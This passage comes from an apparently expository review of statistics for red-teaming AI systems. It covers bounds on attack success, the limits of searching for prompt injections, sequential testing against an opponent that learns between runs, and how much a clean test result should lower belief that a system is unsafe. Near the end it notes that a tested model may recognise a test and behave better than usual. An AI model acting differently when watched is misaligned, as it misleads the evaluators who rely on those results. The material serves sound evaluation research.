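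The guarantee assumes that the cases are independent draws from one source and that, for any fixed design, the chance of a case falling exactly on its edge is zero. It also assumes that the developer built the design by solving a convex optimisation problem, in which any local minimum is also the global one. The action sets must be stated, and the tester must be able to tell for each case whether any action in the set succeeds. The lower bound also requires the versions used to build the design to lie inside those sets.

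Language models don't meet these conditions. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, although Campi and colleagues expect recent theory to extend their results to some non-convex designs. Checking all the actions is harder still. For a band and a disk, a short calculation finds the nearest point on the edge, but nobody can check every injection that might fit in an email. A tester who searches instead will miss some successful actions, count too few cases and get an upper bound that is too low.

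An adversary that chooses which cases arise would also break the assumption that new cases come from the same source. Campi and colleagues allow for a limited shift in the distribution of cases. If the shift moves cases by an average distance of at most $\mu$, and each action set is a ball of radius $R$, then the failure rate on the new cases is at most the original upper bound plus $\mu/R$. In an example with 500 points and $\mu = 0.001$, this limit was 20.9%, while the most damaging shift they constructed produced a failure rate of 11.8%.

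### An opponent that learns between runs

The discussion so far has assumed that the tested agent stays the same from run to run. If it learns, or its developer patches it, a record of earlier successful attacks may be out of date. In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) ask when a tester can still conclude that an attack will work next time.

They illustrate this with a game played with eight stones. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent, which stands for the tested agent, starts by taking two. If the tester also takes two, four remain. The opponent can then win by taking one, but if it mistakenly takes two, the tester takes the last two. If the tester instead takes one on its first turn, five remain, and the opponent's mistake would be to take one rather than two.

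The board is reset after each game, but the opponent remembers earlier games. Each time it meets a position, its chance of making a mistake there shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose this chance starts at 80% and falls by 1% of its current value with each game. After 29 games, the tester will have won about 70% of them on average, but the chance of winning the next game is just under 60%.

Let $q$ be the success rate the tester wants for the next game and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. A procedure is valid if it has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of choosing a strategy whose chance of winning has fallen below $q$. A procedure that never chooses a strategy is valid, so Lyu and Xu also require procedures to be successful. If some strategy's chance of winning starts at least $\Delta$ above $q$ and the opponent improves slowly enough, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ a successful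 procedure must, within a set number of games, choose a strategy that still meets the target.

If an opponent can predict when a procedure will stop, the procedure cannot both avoid strategies that will stop working and reliably choose ones that will keep working. For example, if a rule stops after a certain pattern of wins, an opponent that knows the rule can keep losing at the same rate until the pattern appears, then fix its mistake before the next game. Until then, the results look exactly like those from an opponent that never learns. A valid rule must almost never choose a strategy against the opponent that fixes its mistake, so it must almost never choose one against the opponent that never learns, even though the strategy would keep working. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to choose the strategy doesn't help, because the opponent still knows when the procedure will stop.

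The tester therefore has to keep the stopping time secret. Lyu and Xu's procedure, SPAR, first draws a private random number $U$ between 0 and 1. It then repeats one strategy and compares how well the results fit a success rate slightly above $q$ with how well they fit $q$. Whenever the evidence for the higher rate reaches a new high after a game, SPAR adds at most $\varepsilon$ to a running total. It chooses the strategy when the total reaches $U$. The opponent can calculate the total but doesn't know $U$. Once the strategy's chance of winning has fallen below $q$, the total will grow by at most $\varepsilon$ more on average, so the chance of a wrong choice is at most $\varepsilon$.

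Keeping the stopping time secret makes the test much longer. Even without knowing that time, the opponent could decide in advance to fix its mistake after, for example, game 50. A valid procedure can therefore choose the strategy at any particular time with probability at most $\varepsilon$. To reach a total probability of $1-\varepsilon$, it must spread its choice over at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ possible times, which is 19 for an error of 5% and 999 for an error of 0.1%.

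Against an opponent that never changes, each game multiplies the evidence, so a stricter standard requires only a few more games. The number of games required grows in proportion to $\frac{q(1-q)}{\Delta^2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $\frac{q(1-q)}{\Delta^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ against an opponent that may learn. The table gives both quantities for a target of 60% and a strategy that starts at 65%. It omits constant factors, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

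| Tolerated error | Opponent never changes | Opponent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 288 | 1,920 |
| 1% | 442 | 9,600 |
| 0.1% | 663 | 96,000 |

The constants are quite uncertain. Lyu and Xu prove that, at an error of 5%, at least 120 games are necessary in the worst case and 102,400 are enough for SPAR. The strategy must also keep its advantage for that long. If the opponent can reduce the strategy's chance of winning by more than about 0.04 percentage points per game, no procedure can guarantee both properties in this example.

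The researchers tested an extended version on records of 21 people playing rock-paper-scissors against a bot. The bot tracks whether the player tends to repeat a move, switch to the one that beats it or switch to the one that loses to it, then plays against the most common habit. After round 100, they replaced each person with a procedure that tried these three habits as strategies. Using the same strategy repeatedly makes the bot more likely to predict it.

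With 80 more rounds, a target of 55% and a tolerated error of 5%, the procedure chose a strategy that still met the target in 8.8% of replays. A standard test did so in 4.8%. Since the procedure is wrong at most 5% of the time, it must have chosen no strategy in at least 86% of replays. With 200 rounds, the procedure chose correctly in only 1.6% of replays, and the standard test never chose a strategy. The larger budget had lengthened the first trial of a strategy from two rounds to 32, which gave the bot time to learn it.

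All this assumes that a repaired weakness stays repaired while the tester keeps using the same strategy. Software updates sometimes bring old faults back, and Lyu and Xu leave open how much that would affect the guarantee. A tester who can freeze a copy of the agent avoids the problem, but the result applies only to the copy.

### How much a clean result should change one's mind

A bound limits an attacker's success rate, but a developer usually wants to know whether the system is safe. For that, a test is informative only if it would succeed more often against an unsafe system than against a safe one. Kaur makes this precise. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the test finds a failure in an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in a safe system. After $n$ independent clean trials, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

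$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose an adaptive campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A campaign that finds no failure divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, so someone who began at 50% should now put the chance at 10%.

By contrast, if an unsafe model fails one prompt in 1,000 on a fixed benchmark and a safe one fails one in 2,000, 520 clean prompts should lower the same person's probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 43%. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to lower it as much as the one campaign did. These rates are illustrative and don't come from a real test.

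A high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. If a campaign finds failures in 90% of unsafe systems but also in 85% of safe ones, a clean result lowers the probability that a system is unsafe only from 50% to 40%. A lenient judge can cause this by counting harmless responses as failures. Comparing safe and unsafe systems also requires a definition of "safe" that doesn't depend on the campaign. If "safe" means that this attacker can't break the system, only judging errors can make $q_0$ greater than zero.

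The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want those odds to fall at least 100-fold. With the fixed benchmark, this takes 9,204 clean prompts. Three clean campaigns of the more informative kind would reduce the odds 729-fold if they were independent.

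Repeated campaigns by the same attacker may not be independent. Suppose the attacker always breaks nine out of ten unsafe systems and never breaks the tenth, because it never tries the attack that would work. A second clean campaign by the same attacker adds no evidence of safety, since any system that survived the first because of this blind spot will also survive the second. Kaur recommends repeating the procedure from the start with a different operator or random seed. A new seed probably won't remove a blind spot that comes from the attacker's training, so a different attacker is the better choice.

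To estimate $q_1$, the tester needs a system known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. When a search fails, comparing it with the same search on an undefended system serves the same purpose. Developers often have unsafe systems to test, but Kaur finds that they almost never report how often their tests catch these systems. The estimate of $q_1$ will be too high if the tested model recognises the test and behaves better than the control did. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a system known to be safe. A tester who has only an upper limit on $q_0$ can use it in the formula, but this will understate the evidence from a clean result.
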